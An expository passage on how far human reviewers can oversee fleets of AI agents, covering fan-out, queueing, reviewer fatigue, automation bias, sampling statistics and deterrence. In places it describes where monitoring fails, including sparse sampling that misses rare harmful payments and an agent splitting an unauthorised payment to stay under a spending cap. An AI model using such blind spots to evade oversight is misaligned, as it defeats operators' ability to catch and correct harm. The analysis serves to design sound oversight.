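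Amplification is also easy to overestimate. *Only T3-AI can reach human-level intelligence* (2015) notes that only behaviour informed about the environment counts towards requisite variety. A monitor that raises a hundred types of alert at random therefore adds nothing to the operator's control. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) warns that if the amplifier is itself an AI agent, it is exposed to the same risks as the agents it monitors. The operator then has more agents to oversee.

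Beer also proposed nested supervision, in which each operating unit has its own small version of the whole regulatory structure. Telukunta and colleagues apply this by having each team oversee its own agents within limits the company sets. The invented fleet could have ten teams, each with 100 agents and one reviewer. Head office would set the limits and read ten reports. This removes a central bottleneck and leaves decisions with people who know the work, but each reviewer still faces 20,000 actions a day, so the share that a human checks doesn't rise. Somebody also has to monitor interactions between agents from different teams.

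Nesting therefore needs some form of triage within each team. Telukunta and colleagues recommend that automated systems handle routine variation, AI investigates anomalies, and humans decide the remaining cases. For each case, the human would see the agent's intent, how far it deviated from that intent, and a proposed remedy, with a link to the full record. For the most severe cases, they borrow Beer's "algedonic" channel, an alarm that skips every level of management to reach the accountable person. Someone has to decide in advance how severe a case must be to trigger it.

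They also describe a hypothetical failure at a company whose agents handle IT support. One agent mistakes a harmless login anomaly for a stolen account and records this in a memory that other agents share. The other agents start locking accounts and quarantining devices, and the human support desk receives thousands of tickets, each plausible on its own. The tickets have very little variety because they all have the same cause. Handling them one at a time will overwhelm the staff, but someone who spots the common cause may need only one response. Software that groups related alerts could raise G far more here than software that helps staff close each ticket faster.

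### What an overseer can do and what it will do

Chin and colleagues distinguish a system's intrinsic variety, which is what it can do, from its effective variety, which is what it will do in practice. A heating system configured never to run at full power has less effective variety than intrinsic variety. They argue that Ashby's law concerns effective variety. They mention that in 2014 the Swiss air force had nobody on duty to fly its aircraft outside business hours, so Switzerland had to call on the French and the Italians when an incident occurred outside those hours.

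Similarly, a reviewer with the power to block any payment may approve everything because they are under pressure to keep orders moving. Their effective variety is then a single response, and giving them more powers won't increase it.

This complicates Telukunta and colleagues' evidence from real failures. They collected 62 documented incidents involving AI agents and judged that weaknesses in human supervision played a part in 69% of them. They define such a weakness as a human oversight point that lacked "the capacity, model, or authority to act". Only a lack of capacity resembles the shortage of variety in their argument. A supervisor without authority, for example, would fail regardless of the fleet's size.

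Chin and colleagues argue that enforcing alignment between a system and its parts typically reduces the parts' effective variety, because it constrains how they can react. In a fleet of agents, this gives the operator less to oversee but makes the agents worse at dealing with surprises. A purchasing agent that may only reorder from approved suppliers is easy to supervise but can't find a better supplier. An agent with more freedom may behave predictably for months, but that is weak evidence about what it will do when a dishonest supplier tries to manipulate it.

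V_human may also depend on G, although multiplying the two suggests that they are independent. Chin and colleagues cite research in which endoscopists who continuously used AI became worse at detecting adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. They also describe how the payments company Klarna cut its workforce and credited its AI chatbots, then admitted it had gone too far and started hiring again. If people lose skills or jobs because machines do more of the work, raising G lowers V_human, and doubling G gives the operator less than twice the oversight.

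An operator can check whether this is happening without estimating entropy. Zhu and Cai recommend evaluating oversight by whether people detect problems, how well they intervene, how long they take, how heavy their mental load is, and whether the situation recovers afterwards.

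## How many agents can one person supervise?

An operator whose reviewers can't read everything still has to decide how many agents to assign to each reviewer. Robotics researchers have studied a similar question since the early 2000s, when a military drone took several people to operate and the US Department of Defense wanted one person to control several drones.

In human-robot interaction research, the usual measure is fan-out, an estimate of how many robots one person can operate effectively at once. Olsen and Goodrich derived it from neglect time and interaction time in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003). Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to get the robot working properly again.

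fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time

Suppose an AI agent works alone for 30 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of a person's attention, perhaps to confirm a supplier. Each agent takes up 2 minutes of every 32, so the fan-out is at most 32 ÷ 2 = 16. Reaching that limit would leave the person no spare time and require that no two agents ever need help at once. The invented fleet has 100 agents for each reviewer, so by this formula every agent would have to run for 198 minutes between two-minute interruptions.

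A longer neglect time isn't always an improvement. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a slow robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle, so its user can ignore it for longer, but it also gets less done. A more capable robot may need more elaborate instructions, and writing them can take more time than the robot's independence saves.

### Testing the formula

In 2004, Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* tested the idea with simulated robots that searched mazes for ten targets. Each participant had 18 robots, more than anyone could use, and the researchers measured how many were active on average. Participants raced in groups of eight for prize money, because some of the paid volunteers in earlier trials had hardly tried.

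| Type of robot | Mean fan-out, cluttered maze | Mean fan-out, more open maze |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heads for its goal and stops at any obstacle | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Bounces off obstacles | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Plans a route around nearby obstacles | 5.1 | 9.1 |

The same robots needed help more often in the cluttered maze, so a fan-out figure applies only to the task on which it was measured. An agent that reorders printer paper and one that negotiates contracts would have very different figures even if they ran on the same model.

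Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time in advance, by timing how long a robot could run unaided, but this overestimated how long users left the robots alone. Videos showed users redirecting robots before they got stuck, and giving them short, easy goals because they didn't trust them with longer ones. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates how long a robot can manage alone from how long its supervisor thinks it can. The robot's ability sets the upper bound on fan-out, and actual fan-out falls further below it as the supervisor's estimate gets less accurate. If a cautious supervisor spends 2 minutes checking the 30-minute agent after every 10 minutes of work, the bound drops from 16 agents to 6.

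Interaction time also tends to rise with the number of robots. Olsen and Wood divide it into choosing which robot needs attention, recalling what it was doing, solving its problem and giving it a command. Choosing takes longer when there are more robots, and recalling takes longer when their situations differ. For example, a reviewer who turns from a chair order to a software licence has to learn a new case.

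Robots may also have to wait for help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, asked 12 people to supervise four simulated military drones each. When a drone had a problem, the main cause of delay was that the supervisor hadn't noticed. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of all waiting when the workload was low and 72% when it was high, far more than the time drones spent queueing while the supervisor dealt with another one. Cummings and Mitchell add the waiting time to the formula:

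fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With an average wait of 2 minutes, the bound for the 30-minute agent falls from 16 to 8.5. In the experiment, waiting lowered the estimated capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on the software. The reduction was 36% with the most automated version, in which the computer armed and fired weapons unless the supervisor vetoed this within 30 seconds. People who used another version, which predicted busy periods and suggested changes to the schedule, became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and neglected the drones. Only three people tried each version, so the percentages are rough.

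Cummings and Mitchell also cite several studies in which people performed much worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. By that standard, a person should supervise no more than 11 of the 30-minute agents.

An operator can increase fan-out by giving many robots the same command. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), which describes a system for commanding swarms of robots, cites earlier findings of 8 to 12 robots per operator and notes that group commands reduce the interaction time for each robot. Similarly, a reviewer could approve 50 identical orders for paper with one decision. This doesn't help when each agent has a different problem.

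Fan-out is still in use, and *FleetScape* (2026) relied on it to choose fleet sizes for a study of drone pilots. But fan-out assumes that someone can tell when a robot needs help, which is easy if the robot has stopped at a rock. Olsen and Goodrich mention a harder case, in which a robot moves quickly towards its target but into a dead end, so it looks effective until it has to turn back.

AI agents can make errors long before anything visibly goes wrong. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had an AI model annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The median error occurred 18% of the way through a run, and the median delay before it caused a visible failure was 67% of the run. In a 30-minute run, that would mean an error after about 5 minutes and no visible failure for another 20. A supervisor who waits for signs of trouble would count most of those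 20 minutes as successful independent work.

### Queues and peaks

Average workloads can understate how hard supervision is. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) measured how often a single robot needed human help while it practised manual tasks. From this, it estimates that ten robots would keep one person busy 8.5% to 31% of the time, depending on the task. It warns that these averages set no upper bound on how many robots might call for help at once or how long they would wait.

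Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, shows how delay depends on workload. In its simplest model, cases arrive at random, one reviewer handles them in order, and the handling times vary randomly around an average. If the reviewer can handle μ cases an hour and λ cases arrive, the average time between a case's arrival and its decision is

1 ÷ (μ − λ) hours

This holds as long as λ is smaller than μ. Otherwise the backlog keeps growing. Here are the results for a reviewer who can handle 30 cases an hour:

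| Cases arriving per hour (illustration) | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time to a decision | Average number of open cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 50% | 4 minutes | 1 |
| 24 | 80% | 10 minutes | 4 |
| 27 | 90% | 20 minutes | 9 |
| 29 | 97% | 1 hour | 29 |

When the workload rises 21%, from 24 cases an hour to 29, decisions take six times as long. The extra time lengthens the agents' wait or, if they keep working, the detection delay.

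The delay occurs because arrival and handling times are irregular. If a case arrived exactly every two and a half minutes and took exactly two minutes to handle, no case would wait. The formula assumes that cases arrive independently, but copies of one AI model that use the same suppliers' websites will often have problems at the same time.

Suppose the reviewer receives 192 cases in an eight-hour day, which is still an average of 24 an hour. A large supplier changes its order form, and 66 of the cases arrive in one hour, with 18 in each of the others. At the end of the busy hour, 36 cases are left over, and a new case waits 72 minutes for review. Because 18 more cases arrive every hour, the backlog shrinks by only 12 an hour and takes three hours to clear. An operator that wants decisions on payments within ten minutes therefore has to staff for its worst hour, not the daily average, or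 hold back some of its agents when the queue gets long.

Cases wait much less when reviewers share a queue. If ten teams have one reviewer each, and each team produces 24 cases an hour, a case waits an average of 8 minutes for review. If the ten reviewers share a single queue of 240 cases an hour, the average wait is about 25 seconds, because a case waits only when all ten are busy. Beer's nested supervision gives up this advantage by keeping reviewers within their teams. However, a shared queue works this well only if any reviewer can judge any case as quickly as the team's own reviewer could, which is doubtful for anything more complicated than a paper order.

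### Tired reviewers

The queueing formula treats the hundredth decision of the day as being as good as the first. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who gets worse with every case. The model uses 125 actions by coding agents, such as deleting files or deploying software, which Turan labelled by hand. An AI guard gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100, and a human has to review every action at or above a chosen threshold. The reviewer is perfectly reliable up to a capacity of C reviews. At review number ℓ, the reliability is

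r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Each review beyond the reviewer's capacity therefore lowers the chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, until the chance falls to 20%. For a reviewer with a capacity of 25, it reaches 20% at the 65th review.

Dangerous actions can get through because the guard never escalates them or because a tired reviewer approves them. Escalating more actions reduces the guard's misses but increases the reviewer's, so there is a best rate somewhere in between:

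| Reviewer's capacity | Best escalation rate | Danger that gets through at that rate | Danger that gets through if everything is escalated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Reviewer fatigue greatly changes the advice. Turan also calculated the best policy for a reviewer who never tires, treating a missed catastrophe as 50 times as bad as a false alarm, and found that it was to escalate almost everything.

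Turan acknowledges that the simulation's main result follows directly from its assumed fatigue curve, which no one has fitted to real reviewers. The curve doesn't account for recovery after a break. It also starts from a perfect reviewer, so according to Turan the danger that gets through is a lower bound for this guard. About two-thirds of the 125 actions are dangerous, compared with one in 10,000 in the invented fleet, so the percentages can't predict a real operator's losses. But if real reviewers tire in roughly this way, each routine order an operator sends them makes them slightly less likely to stop a fraudulent one.

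Reviewers may also disagree about what to stop. Turan had three AI personas, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance, rate the same actions. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. The pragmatic persona rated 87 of the actions safe, and the cautious one only 45. AI personas are a poor substitute for human raters, who might agree more or less.

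People judging agents' work have had a similar difficulty. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), twelve employees of a large technology company judged whether an agent's output was correct, and could answer that they had too little information. The researchers had planned which outputs would be right and which wrong, but realised during the study that "insufficient information" was a valid answer for several of them.

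### What people catch

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people notice an agent's mistakes. Each of 36 participants completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another two, it contained an error that made the automatic checks fail, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, it contained a silent defect, an error that the checks didn't detect. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

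Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first three tasks. After seeing how their solutions had done, they fixed 51% in the last three. In 79% of the cases where they missed a defect, they still rated their confidence in the solution 4 or 5 out of 5. An operator therefore can't rely on reviewers to say when a task is too hard for them.

Few of the failures happened because people didn't check. In 65 of the 71 silent-defect tasks, participants did something beyond the compulsory check, but often it couldn't have revealed the error. In one task, the program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would expose this, because the balance should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example might not. Participants produced evidence of the defect in 35 of the 71 tasks, and in five of those they saw it but didn't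 realise what it meant.

One likely cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system suggests instead of looking for evidence. Dissanayake and colleagues trace such concerns back to Lisanne Bainbridge, who wrote in 1983 about the "ironies of automation", one of which is that supervisors get out of practice. In interviews for the same project, one regular user of AI said they checked its work at first, then stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job.

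A visible failure may restore attention only briefly. Participants caught half of the silent defects that came straight after a task with failed checks. When they had completed a correct task in between, they caught one in 11. Only six people were in the second group, so the result is tentative. If it holds, it would be a problem for fleets, where a reviewer may see thousands of harmless actions between two harmful ones.

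Participants in the study spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. If an agent that runs alone for 30 minutes needed this much attention, one person could supervise about six agents at 5.8 minutes each, but fewer than four at 10.8. An operator that measures interaction time by watching hurried reviewers will overestimate how many agents each reviewer can handle. The extra time may not explain why participants fixed the defect, since people also take longer once they have found something to fix. The defects also varied in difficulty, with detection rates from 8% to 75% across tasks, and some participants said they checked less because nothing was at stake.

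Supervision also takes time before an agent starts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers oversaw coding agents from configuration and planning through to verification. A fan-out figure that counts only the minutes spent on alerts leaves out the time spent on configuration and planning.

Passi and Singh of the research institute Data & Society did fieldwork in a laboratory where biologists and computer scientists test agents on routine analyses. In *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), they argue that effective oversight has four components. The supervisor needs to know what the agent can and can't do, observe enough of its work, have real control over it, and intervene in time. They found that agent developers concentrate on intervention, for example by adding approval prompts, and neglect knowledge and observation, which are harder to provide.

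One agent in the laboratory had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those, but it used a single fly to represent the whole group. By luck, its answer still fell within the accepted range. The researchers discovered the error only when they looked at how the agent had reached its result. Even an alert reviewer would have approved the result if they had seen only the final figures.

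A supervisor can rarely read the full record. In a study that Passi and Singh cite, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words to answer one geography question. At 240 words a minute, reading them would take half an hour, and a two-minute review would cover about 7% of the text.

Checking a well-chosen cue can take much less time. The laboratory's lead researcher checked one analysis of walking flies by plotting the positions of a left and a right leg. The two lines should rise and fall alternately, and if they don't, something has gone wrong. For purchasing agents, a similar cue might be whether the bank account on an invoice matches the one on file. Such cues reveal only the errors they were chosen to detect. In the fly analysis, an agent could shift every label by one video frame and the plot would still look plausible.

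Passi and Singh add that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people become complacent and failures are harder to notice. However, more reliable agents also need help less often, which lengthens neglect time and increases fan-out. One person can therefore keep more of them working, but may be less likely to catch each remaining mistake.

### Why robotaxis are a poor guide

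Robotaxis are an example of a few people looking after many machines. If a driverless car can't tell whether a road is closed or a parked lorry is about to move, it can contact a remote assistant, who looks at its camera images and advises it. The car typically still drives itself. Suppose a car goes two hours between requests and each request takes one minute. The fan-out is then 121 cars per assistant, or about 85 if assistants should be busy no more than 70% of the time.

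Applying a ratio like this to a fleet of purchasing agents would be a mistake. The ratio depends on how often cars ask for help, and a car usually asks because it has detected that it is stuck. An agent that has been deceived by a fake supplier has no reason to ask, so the ratio leaves out the time someone needs to find the agent's payment.

A car waiting for an answer can often stop safely, although it may block traffic, whereas stopping an agent after it has made a payment won't bring the money back. Many driving mistakes also become obvious without the assistant's help, because passengers complain, other drivers honk or the car hits something, but the victim of a well-made fake invoice may not find out for weeks.

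The questions differ too. A remote assistant can often answer from a few camera images, and road rules are much the same from one street to the next. Someone reviewing a supply contract may need to read the contract, look up the supplier and find out what the company wanted. If answering takes 20 minutes instead of one, a two-hour neglect time gives a fan-out of 7, even if every agent asks for help exactly when it should.

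## What can an operator learn by checking only a sample?

An operator might check a sample of its agents' actions to estimate how often they cause harm, to catch individual harmful actions, or to deter agents from taking them. A sample that is good for one purpose can be useless for another. In the invented fleet, ten reviewers check 1,800 of the 200,000 consequential actions a day. Within a few weeks they can put a useful upper bound on the fleet's harm rate, but they will miss about 99% of the harmful actions during that time.

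### Estimating the harm rate

The operator has to pick the sample at random, so that every action has the same chance of selection, to get a reliable estimate. If reviewers pick the traces that are quickest to read, they learn how often short traces contain harm, but the rate in long traces may be quite different.

Suppose reviewers check n random actions and find x harmful ones. Their best estimate of the harm rate is x/n, but chance can make this higher or lower than the true rate. The exact 95% binomial interval gives the range of true rates compatible with what they found. At the upper end of the range, the probability of finding x or fewer harmful actions is 2.5%, and at the lower end, the probability of finding x or more is 2.5%. An operator that only worries about the rate being too high can drop the lower limit and set the upper limit at the rate where the probability of finding x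 or fewer is 5%.

The calculation is short if the reviewers find nothing. With a true harm rate of p, the chance that n independent checks all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the upper limit:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3, and it becomes 4.6 for 99% confidence. Drug companies use the rule for side effects that never appeared in their trials, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975.

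If a day's 1,800 checks turn up no harmful actions, the invented fleet's harm rate could still be as high as 1 in 600, or 333 harmful actions a day. That figure is an upper limit, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that using such a limit as an estimate of frequency can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. Lowering the limit to 1 in 10,000 would take the whole team 17 working days, or about 30,000 checks with no harm found.

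A clean run of that length is unlikely unless the fleet is a good deal safer than 1 in 10,000. At exactly that rate, 30,000 checks would turn up three harmful actions on average, and the chance of finding none would be 5%. Each harmful action the reviewers find raises the number of checks they need:

| Harmful actions found (illustration) | Checks needed for an upper limit of 1 in 10,000 | Working days for ten reviewers |
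| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 30,000 | 17 |
| 1 | 47,400 | 27 |
| 2 | 63,000 | 35 |
| 3 | 77,500 | 44 |

The operator has to choose a row before it starts sampling. If it keeps extending the sample until the result looks good enough, it can no longer claim 95% confidence. The harm rate also has to stay the same for all those weeks, which is a strong assumption in an open market.

A sample of 0.9% sounds hopelessly small, but for a large fleet the share hardly matters. What counts is the number of checks:

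| Actions per day (illustration) | Share covered by 1,800 checks | Highest harm rate compatible with 1,800 clean checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 | 90% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 20,000 | 9% | 1 in 645 |
| 200,000 | 0.9% | 1 in 604 |
| 2,000,000 | 0.09% | 1 in 602 |

The share of actions checked makes a real difference only when the sample covers most of them. *Missing data as data* gives the example of a city where nobody in the sample reports a burglary, which is much stronger evidence if the sample is 99% of the population than if it is 10%. An operator can therefore grow its fleet tenfold and measure the harm rate just as precisely with the same ten reviewers. But the same rate then means ten times as many harmful actions, so a limit on the rate that was tolerable for the small fleet may not be for the large one.

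All of these figures assume that reviewers recognise harm when they see it. When a study reports that a drug had no serious side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If reviewers recognise only half of the harmful actions they check, 30,000 checks that find no harm only put the limit at 2 in 10,000, and getting to 1 in 10,000 takes 34 days. Half is about the share of silent defects that programmers fixed in the later tasks of Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment.

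The binomial formula also treats every check as independent. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) tested AI models on arithmetic with a tool that sometimes returned faulty values. Because several traces shared the same question, it reports a second set of intervals that account for the overlap. If copies of one model place orders on the same supplier's page, checking ten of those orders may give an operator little more information than checking one.

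Missing traces can also distort the estimate. One model in the arithmetic test was correct in 83.1% of all its traces but in 95.3% of those that produced an answer, because many of the others had hit the step limit or stopped early. An operator that samples only completed orders could overrate its fleet in the same way.

### Catching individual failures

Suppose the reviewers check a random share s of all actions, and the fleet takes m harmful ones. Each harmful action has a chance of 1 − s of staying out of the sample, so the chance that they all stay out is (1 − s)ᵐ. The chance that the sample contains at least one is therefore

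1 − (1 − s)ᵐ

With s = 0.9% and m = 20, the chance of a hit is about 17% a day. The reviewers would wait six days on average for their first hit. They would need 17 days to be 95% sure of at least one, the same as for the clean run above, because the calculation is the same. By then the fleet would have taken 340 harmful actions, and the reviewers would have seen about three of them.

Catching most of the harmful actions takes far more people than catching one. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the day's 20 harmful actions, the company would have to check 14% of all actions, which takes 155 reviewers. To have a 95% chance of seeing a particular one, such as a payment that would ruin the company, it would have to check 95%, which takes 1,056 reviewers.

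If all the harm comes from one agent, reviewers get earlier warning by spreading their checks across the fleet than by reading everything a few agents did. Suppose one compromised agent takes all 20 harmful actions. If the reviewers check 1,800 actions from across the fleet, they have the usual 17% chance of seeing at least one of the 20. If they instead read all 1,800 actions taken by nine randomly chosen agents, the chance that the compromised agent is among the nine is only 0.9%. When it is, they find all 20 harmful actions at once, so the expected number of finds is the same either way.

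Small samples can be very effective against common failures. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes a check on the people who answer for AI-written research and code. Independent auditors pick a piece of work and question the people responsible for it in something like an oral exam, without AI help. If nobody can explain an important part of the work, the company must pause any release that depends on it until somebody can.

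Bodkin and colleagues calculate that if a quarter of all contributions would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. That makes a modest budget for a quarter of a year, even with meetings of up to ninety minutes. They want to detect a general loss of understanding, and a single failure is enough to trigger closer scrutiny. The same formula is much less encouraging at the harm rate of the invented fleet:

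| Failure rate | Random checks for a 99% chance of finding at least one | One reviewer's time at 180 checks a day (illustration) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 17 | About half an hour |
| 5% | 90 | Half a day |
| 1% | 459 | Two and a half days |
| 0.01% | 46,050 | 256 days |

If a software update sent a quarter of the agents' orders to the wrong address, one reviewer checking a sample would notice within a morning. Bodkin and colleagues accept that when failures are rare, auditors need cues about where to look. They would still choose some audits at random, because otherwise nobody could tell whether understanding was getting better or worse.

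Repeating an audit raises the chance of catching a fault that persists. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who inspects 8 of a company's 20 data controls and detects a deficiency in an inspected control 80% of the time. The chance of catching a particular deficiency is 0.8 × 8/20 = 32% in one audit and 1 − 0.68³ = 69% over three. The book concludes that raising the detection rate, or improving the choice of controls to inspect, achieves more than hiring auditors.

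This advice is reasonable for someone who already inspects 40% of the controls, but it works poorly for a fleet. Even perfect reviewers who check 0.9% of actions have a 0.9% chance of catching a particular one. Repeated audits help find a deficient control because it is still there the next time, but they don't help catch a single payment to a fake supplier. An agent that keeps paying the same fake supplier is more like the deficient control, and the reviewers will eventually find it.

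### Rare events in network traffic

Network engineers have long used this kind of sampling, because a router on a busy link forwards packets (the small units into which computers split data) too fast to examine each one. According to *Revisiting the Issues On Netflow Sample and Export Performance* (2007), routers nearly always record one in every N packets and calculate their statistics from those. This gives a good estimate of the packet rate but can badly distort other statistics.

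Sampling also distorts the record of flows. A flow is the set of packets that belong to one exchange between two computers. *Towards Informative Statistical Flow Inversion* (2007) describes a router that keeps each packet with a probability of one half. The router misses half of the one-packet flows and a quarter of the two-packet flows, and another half of the two-packet flows look as if they had only one packet. *XNET* (2026) reports that large networks often keep only one packet in 1,000 or fewer. At that rate, a video stream of 10,000 packets is practically certain to appear in the records, while an attack that needs five packets has a 0.5% chance. Targeted attacks often consist of small flows to addresses the network has rarely or never contacted, so routine sampling is likely to miss the traffic that security staff most want to see.

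An operator who samples agents' actions has the same blind spot. If the invented fleet places 5,000 orders a day with its regular paper supplier, reviewers will check about 45 of them each day. After 17 days, they will have read about 765 of these orders and will know a lot about that supplier, but they will have had only a 0.9% chance of seeing a single payment to a fake one.

The operator can sample suppliers instead of actions. If the agents deal with 4,000 suppliers a day, the reviewers could pick 1,800 of them at random and check one order from each, which raises the chance of examining the fake supplier's payment to 45%. But this sample over-represents orders from small suppliers, so the operator has to reweight the results to estimate the fleet's harm rate. The operator could also pick suppliers it considers risky more often than others.

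Sampling single actions can also hide patterns that span several actions. Suppose an agent splits one large unauthorised payment into five small ones to stay under a spending cap. The sample has a 4.4% chance of including at least one of the five, and about a 6 in 100 billion chance of including all of them. A reviewer who sees only one sees an ordinary small payment. Sampling whole tasks would keep the five together, but the sample would cover fewer tasks.

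### Choosing where to probe

Existing logs can be a poor basis for judging a new agent that will act differently from its predecessor. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (Li, Bi and Ding, 2026) uses the term "audit blind spots" for situations that the new agent will often meet but that rarely occur in its predecessor's logs. More logs from the predecessor won't help if it never got into those situations. The paper's method adds a limited number of probes, which are trial runs designed to lead into the blind spots.

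To decide which probes to run, they compare how often the new agent will meet each situation with how often that situation appears in the combined data from logs and probes:

Ψ = Σ (share of the new agent's activity)² ÷ (share of the data)

Ψ is 1 if the data match the new agent's activity exactly, and grows without limit as the share of the data covering a situation the agent will meet falls to zero. Under certain conditions, the expected squared error of the performance estimate is at most proportional to Ψ divided by the number of runs.

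In a simplified example, a company has records of 1,000 purchases, 10 of them software licences, and wants to deploy a new agent that will spend half its time on licences. Ψ is 0.5²/0.01 + 0.5²/0.99 = 25.25. Another 100 purchases in the same proportions would reduce the error limit by 9%. If the company instead makes 100 test purchases of licences, licences rise to 10% of the data, Ψ falls to 2.78 and the error limit falls by 90%.

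The auditor doesn't know these shares exactly in practice, and can't place an agent directly in a chosen situation, because the agent has to reach it through a sequence of actions. Li and colleagues therefore run the probes in three rounds and update their estimates after each. In a small simulated maze with 100 logged runs, the mean squared error of the estimate was 8.8 from the logs alone. Adding five probes that acted at random only reduced it to 8.5. Five runs of the new agent reduced it to 0.74, and five designed probes reduced it to 0.085. With 200 probes, the new agent's own runs and the designed probes did almost equally well. The method also beat the alternatives in six of seven tests on a simulator with recorded road traffic.

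Li and colleagues estimate an agent's average performance and leave the rare worst outcomes to future work. An agent that buys licences correctly 9,999 times and then signs one disastrous contract still has a high average. They also assume that the auditor knows how likely the new agent is to take each action in each situation, and they didn't test the method on agents built on language models. For now, their results support making test purchases in unfamiliar markets before a launch, but they don't offer a way to find one bad payment in 10,000.

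### Deterrence

Sampling could prevent harm without catching much of it if agents behaved better because they might be checked. The idea comes from the economics of crime. Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), a reprint of an essay from 1968, treats an offence as a calculation in which the offender weighs the gain against the chance and severity of punishment. The offender refrains if

chance of inspection × penalty > gain

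A heavy penalty can in principle make up for rare checks. If reviewers check 0.9% of actions, the penalty for a harmful action has to be more than 111 times the gain from it, or 222 times if they recognise only half of the harmful actions they check.

This treats the inspection rate as fixed, but in an inspection game the inspectors also respond to incentives. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) sets out the standard version. An offender gains g from a violation and loses p if caught. An inspector loses k on each inspection and gains r for each violation found. If the violation rate is x, an inspection yields xr − k on average, so inspectors are indifferent when x = k/r. If the inspection rate is y, a violation yields g − yp on average, so offenders are indifferent when y = g/p. The game is in equilibrium at these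 two rates because neither side can do better by changing.

Raising the penalty doesn't lower the violation rate, which is 0.2% if an inspection costs $2 and finding a violation is worth $1,000. Doubling the penalty only halves the inspection rate, because inspectors stop looking when they find too little to justify the cost, and start again when violations are common enough to be worth finding. An operator can avoid this by committing to a sampling rate and keeping to it even when reviewers find nothing, although a manager looking for savings will want to cut it then.

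Ishikawa and Fontanari also simulate populations in which everyone copies more successful peers. In these, heavy penalties do suppress violations, because chance fluctuations are more likely to wipe violators out. But this effect vanishes when the people being inspected vastly outnumber the inspectors. Violations that start below k/r then take over completely, because inspectors give up before violations are common enough to reward them. Reviewers on a salary with a daily quota needn't behave this way, and AI agents don't necessarily copy their most successful colleagues, so the result is more useful as a warning about incentives than as a forecast for fleets.

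It is less clear what would count as a penalty for an AI agent, which has no money or freedom of its own to lose. Shutting down an agent or taking away its payment tool only removes that agent's ability to do harm, and the other 999 agents may never learn of it.

Developers can penalise a model through training. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, apply Becker's reasoning to a model that solves problems and a second model that decides whether to audit the answers. They say that a model has an "incentive" towards a behaviour only if the training signal makes the behaviour more likely, so they don't need to suppose that it thinks about punishment. Training discourages misbehaviour if

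chance of audit × (reward for good behaviour − reward when caught) > training advantage of misbehaving

The auditing model also learns, and as in the inspection game, heavier penalties weaken its incentive to audit. No fixed set of rewards makes training settle on what the designer wants, which is good behaviour with few audits. Agarwal and colleagues therefore adjust the rewards during training. In tests with a small model that wrote programs, this cut hallucinations by up to 52%.

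An operator that rents its model from a developer usually can't do this, and even one that can would have little to train on. In the invented fleet, for example, reviewers find only about one harmful action every five or six days.

Unless an agent is retrained, a penalty can affect its behavior only through the text it reads. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) gives purchasing agents prompts that mention a fine, from $2,400 described as "unlikely but possible" to $7,200 described as "likely". Because the size and likelihood of the fine rise together, comparing the levels can't separate the effect of a higher fine from that of a more likely one.

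Experiments with public goods games give some reason to doubt that the threat of punishment deters AI agents. Players in these games decide how many tokens to put into a shared pot, and in some versions they can pay to punish others. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), the option to punish raised human contributions in the final round by about 12 tokens out of 20, while contributions by AI agents fell by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens, depending on the size of the model. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that some models contributed as much as humans in groups that allowed both punishment and reward, but all the models preferred to reward, while humans mostly punished. The paper questions whether the models understand deterrence at all. Contributing tokens in a game is very different from paying invoices, and newer models may respond differently, but an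 operator shouldn't rely on deterrence without testing it on its own agents.

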